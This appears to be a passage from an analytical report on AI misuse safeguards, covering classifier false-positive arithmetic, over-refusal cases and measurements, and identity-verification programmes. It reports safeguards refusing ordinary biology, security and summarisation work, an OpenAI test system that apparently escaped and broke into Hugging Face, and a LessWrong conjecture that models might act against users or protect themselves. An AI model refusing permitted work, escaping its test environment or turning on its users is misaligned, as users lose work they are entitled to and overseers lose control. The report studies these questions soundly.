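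Forecasting can have the same effect as holding back a model for longer, because it lets defenders start preparing earlier. If the middle defender starts six months before the first closed model reaches the dangerous level, it has 11 months to prepare instead of 5, and the share still open falls from 56% to 28%. If defenders do nothing until the attacks begin, the delay postpones the harm but leaves them just as exposed when it comes.

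The formula counts weaknesses and doesn't measure harm. Closing half of the weaknesses may prevent less than half of the damage, because attackers can move to the targets that remain, as a thief moves on from a locked car. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, even 3% may be too many.

Evidence from the autumn of 2026 suggests that publishing a security fix can help attackers if users wait weeks to receive it. Browser developers often publish the code for a fix before they deliver the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

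Defenders can also run short of people. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious flaws that became known that October. Lambert thinks repairs have sped up, but cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks are under strain. If flaws are found faster than defenders can fix them, the half-life will get longer at a time when faster repairs are needed.

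Defenders also have to keep preparing, because open models eventually catch up with each advance in closed ones. AISI found in December that open models had become better at hacking since July, while the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same. A hospital that spent those months preparing for July's open models would still have been unprepared for December's.

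## What do soft barriers cost the people they are not aimed at?

Nearly everyone who encounters an AI safeguard means no harm, so even an accurate safeguard can flag far more honest people than dangerous ones. Safeguards take up honest users' time, interrupt their work and reduce their privacy.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations with an AI model are harmful. This rate is an assumption, since no AI company appears to have published a reliable figure. A classifier that catches 78% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones would flag 78 harmful conversations and 9,999 legitimate ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations (78 of 10,077) would be harmful.

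Zhang and colleagues reported these two rates for self-assessment, in which Claude rates each conversation after replying, though they measured agreement with a stronger classifier and not proven harm. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of conversations that are harmful, d is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier detects, and f is its false-positive rate. If b is 1 in 10,000, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.008% for half of the flags to be correct.

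A second check can clear many of the legitimate conversations that the first one flags by mistake. The table adds a hypothetical check that confirms 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the legitimate ones.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Flags that are right after one check | Flags that are right after two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 99% |
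| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 88% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 41% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 7% |

When 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, the second check cuts the number of flags from 10,077 to 170. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the work falls from about 840 hours to 14. But the second check misses 8 of the 78 harmful conversations that the first one flagged. It also helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of the flagged legitimate conversations, because the same features triggered both checks, only 3% of the remaining flags would be correct.

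Anthropic does not use self-assessment to block people. The system groups the flags by organisation each night, and accounts with several high-risk flags in one day go to the safety team, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The system would have worked poorly as a live filter, cutting attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in tests.

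Grouping flags by account is a second check that clears people who set off a flag by accident. If an honest user has 20 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of being flagged, they will get three or more flags on about one day in 1,000. Someone with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly get that many. But grouping does much less for people whose ordinary work looks suspicious. A security analyst's conversations resemble one another, so a classifier that flags one will probably flag others.

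Probably almost none of the 133 million contractor chats that The Next Web described came from people who meant harm. When harmful intent is that rare, we should expect nearly every flag to be a false alarm, even with a very good classifier.

Filters that block people need a much lower false-positive rate than monitors do. In one test described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a first stage sent about 10% of traffic to a second, more thorough one. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million, compared with 0.38%, or 3,800 in a million, for Anthropic's previous design. The filter is meant to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even if as many as 1 in 10,000 exchanges included such a request, at least 400 of those 500 flags would be wrong.

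### What people complained about in 2026

Some of the loudest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) describes how Hugging Face's main cloud-based model refused to help the company investigate the break-in by OpenAI's escaped test system. Switching to an open-weight model delayed the company's response, and Bianco argues that most organisations could not have switched so quickly.

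Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, which sells incident-response services, so he has a commercial interest in how security teams buy and use AI. He gives no figure for how often such refusals happen, but he recommends that security teams record their own refusal rates, which would provide that evidence. Still, the Hugging Face case is serious because the delay came during a live break-in.

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer described a more ordinary case. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He finished with the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

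Anthropic says people don't need special permission to review their own code or patch known issues, so blocking the repair looks like a false positive. The developer also wanted to know whether published attacks would work against his service. Anthropic restricts that kind of test on purpose, because an attacker would run the same test.

Safeguards have also interrupted work that had nothing to do with finding flaws. The technology writer Loukides had used Claude every day for a couple of months to summarise articles from about a dozen well-known websites. One day Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards flagged the task. When he asked why, Claude pointed to the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in the task's description of one site. Claude had written that description, and Loukides says it was inaccurate. He reworded it, but the original session kept returning the same error whatever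 he typed, so he lost everything in it.

The task then ran in a new session. Loukides had also changed the wording, so we can't tell from his account which change solved the problem. His wider complaint is that users can't know the limits in advance and that the limits can change overnight. A blocked task disrupts people more when they have built a daily routine around it.

### How often do safeguards block harmless requests?

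We can't judge how common the problem is from complaints, because people whose requests go through have nothing to write about. Similarly, we can't judge from videos from Maho how many people obeyed the sign.

The available measurements vary greatly by subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test of Claude Fable 5, used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam set. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all of them.

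| Subject | Questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% is a poor guide to normal use, because the tester chose subjects close to the filters' targets. With only fifteen questions per subject, the true rate for high-school biology could have been as low as about 80%, which would still make the model nearly useless to a biology teacher.

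Professional testers saw a similar pattern. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 switched to the older model on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's figure at launch was under 5% of sessions.

These figures are compatible because an average doesn't show which users are blocked most. Suppose that 2% of conversations are about biology, and that a filter blocks 90% of those and nothing else. It blocks only 1.8% of all conversations, which sounds tolerable, but a biologist has nine out of ten conversations about biology blocked.

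Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, suggest much less over-refusal than the complaints do. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal on questions about general policy and users' wellbeing, and the card for Claude Opus 5 reports that its rate of refusing harmless requests is among the lowest of recent models. Those results mostly concern refusals by the model itself, on subjects where few people complain. On programming tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones.

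Much of the over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This gave everyone else the model sooner but left biologists with an older model's answers. The 85% cut in biology blocks came about two months later, when Anthropic retrained the filter.

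Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it can widen or narrow. Loukides explains the trade-off with a curve that engineers use to judge classifiers. Setting a classifier to block more requests means it misses fewer harmful ones but also stops more harmless ones.

A better classifier can refuse fewer harmless queries and also be harder to defeat, though. Anthropic reports that its newer filters refused 87% fewer harmless queries than the first generation, and that testers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. In a test of the earlier design, they had found 13 in 695,000, a rate nearly four times as high. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the newer test turned up only one weakness.

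Better classifiers can't solve the whole problem, because some harmful and harmless requests are identical. A vaccine developer may need to grow the same virus as someone planning an attack. Their requests differ only in who is asking and why, and a filter that reads only the conversation can't verify either.

### Proving who you are

The main remedy is verified access, in which people prove their identity and purpose and the company relaxes some limits for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

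| Tier | Intended for | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing attacks and confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

An applicant signs in to a verification portal and applies as an individual or a business. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while a business also gives its registration details. The applicant then describes the security work, confirms that certain protections are in place and accepts the terms. In many organisations, an administrator must also turn on access. Red Team applicants must provide evidence such as professional certificates or a past test report, and Anthropic reviews Specialized applications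 with the US government.

The wait for the lowest tier is now two days, down from a target of seven business days in an October version of the programme's page. Two days is reasonable for planned work but far too long for a team that discovers a break-in at midnight, so a security team has to apply before it needs access.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, requires individuals to have a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key before they can start the identity check, according to OpenAI. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes a government ID. The security key helps protect verified accounts from thieves, who could otherwise use them without being vetted. Anthropic makes members replace their access keys at least every seven days, presumably for the same reason. One activist in Anthropic's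 misuse report relied entirely on stolen keys.

Applicants also give up some privacy. Persona, a contractor, holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. The company may also create and store a template of the face's geometry, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their conversations so it can look for misuse, although organisations that already have an exemption can keep it. Having conversations retained may matter more than the selfie to someone working on confidential code.

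Many honest people can't get in at all:

- Anthropic's programme excludes free accounts, and its identity check rejects digital IDs and temporary paper ones.
- Independent researchers can't apply for the Red Team tier, and a small testing firm without an industry listing needs to be at least a year old and have two certified testers.
- Anthropic may turn down organisations because of the country they operate in, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.
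- OpenAI refuses anyone under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region.

Mistakes are hard to appeal. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* passed the contractor's check but was still refused and could not find out why. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, another user described about ten failed attempts to verify their identity from Saudi Arabia. Two posts can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI says its support staff can neither override a decision nor explain the checks behind it. The company has also admitted removing some individuals' access because of its own technical error and asked them to apply again.

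Verification lowers the base rate of malicious users. Suppose 1,000 honest professionals and 10 malicious people apply, and the check approves 80% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. The approved group contains 800 honest people and one malicious person, so the malicious share falls from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 800. A filter can then be far more lenient with this group. But 200 honest people are left without this access, and one malicious person now has a less restricted model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges this risk, saying that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

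### Do determined users escape the cost?

Bianco and the developer argue that safeguards burden defenders while attackers choose a model that doesn't refuse. Honest users probably do lose more time in total than attackers. If each of the 9,999 wrongly flagged conversations in the first example led to a block that wasted ten minutes, honest users would lose about 1,700 hours. The people behind the 100 harmful conversations would lose 700 hours if each needed seven hours to get past the safeguards, but only about eight hours if each could switch to an equally good unprotected model in five minutes.

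Counting the hours lost isn't enough to judge whether a safeguard is worthwhile, because delaying an attack by an hour may prevent far more damage than delaying a school lesson by an hour causes. In the same example, a filter wrongly blocks 128 conversations for every harmful one it stops. If each wrongful block wastes $10 worth of somebody's time, each correct block has to prevent about $1,280 of harm on average to justify the wrongful ones. If nine in ten of the people it stops do the same damage with another model, only one correct block in ten prevents any harm, and each of those has to prevent about $12,800 on average.

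The claim that filters can slow defenders more than attackers is most convincing for routine hacking help, where open-weight models are only a few months behind and defenders often work against the clock. A defender's company may also forbid staff to send data to unapproved models, while attackers don't have to follow such rules.

The argument is much weaker for biology, where a single success could cost far more than $12,800, and where a researcher who was blocked while planning bird flu experiments got mostly clerical help from weaker Claude models. Many malicious users also don't go elsewhere. Anthropic's misuse report describes spies, criminals and propagandists who kept using Claude despite its safeguards, perhaps because it was better or more convenient than the alternatives. The argument also leaves out people who are only tempted, who may give up after one refusal.

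Honest users can also switch to other models. Hugging Face and the developer both moved to open models, and Loukides got his summary from a smaller Claude model. Good substitutes therefore reduce both the harm and the benefit of over-blocking. People who need the best model for sensitive work and can't get verified, such as a biologist developing drugs, lose the most. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme for the life sciences too.

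### Could resistance to misuse distort a model's behaviour?

In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, simeon_c (2026) argues that training a model to resist misuse may also make it behave badly towards honest users. He bases this conjecture on one incident, in which an AI system in effect refused to obey his cofounder.

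His argument is that safeguards have to withstand persistent, skilful attempts to manipulate the model, and he thinks a human who could resist them all would have to be paranoid. A model trained to the same standard might become suspicious of anything close to a forbidden subject. It might then act against its user, or try to gain power or protect itself. Researchers call this misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers or users don't want.

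One incident can't establish this. The same behaviour might come from another part of the training or from the system's instructions. Anthropic's results for Sonnet 5 are also some evidence against a steep trade-off, since the model improved on its predecessor in both resistance to misuse and most measures of alignment. But much else changed between the two models, and general averages could miss a problem confined to cybersecurity.

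simeon_c proposes testing the idea with a series of prompts that range from close to cybersecurity to clearly unrelated. He predicts that misaligned behaviour will rise steeply as the subject gets closer. Such a rise would fit his theory, but cybersecurity tasks also tend to give a model more access to computers and so more chances to misbehave. Another of his proposals avoids this problem by comparing versions of a model with different levels of built-in safeguards and outside filters on the same prompts. That would also show whether filters alone cause any distortion, which he suspects only weakly.

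He also wants AI companies to work out what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models. If closed models account for more than half, he thinks developers should remove the built-in cybersecurity safeguards. This test has the same flaw as counting the people at the fence at Maho, because it includes only attackers whom the safeguards failed to stop. A high share could mean that the safeguards achieve little, or that they stop most attackers and many more would succeed without them.

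He would prefer to remove most cybersecurity safeguards, help companies use AI for defence, and, for biology, keep the filters outside the model but drop the safeguards trained into it. The case for relaxing cybersecurity limits can be made without his conjecture, since it also rests on false positives and on how easily attackers can switch. Removing the trained-in biology safeguards is harder to justify on present evidence, because it would take away a layer of protection against the most damaging kind of misuse to prevent a distortion that nobody has yet measured.
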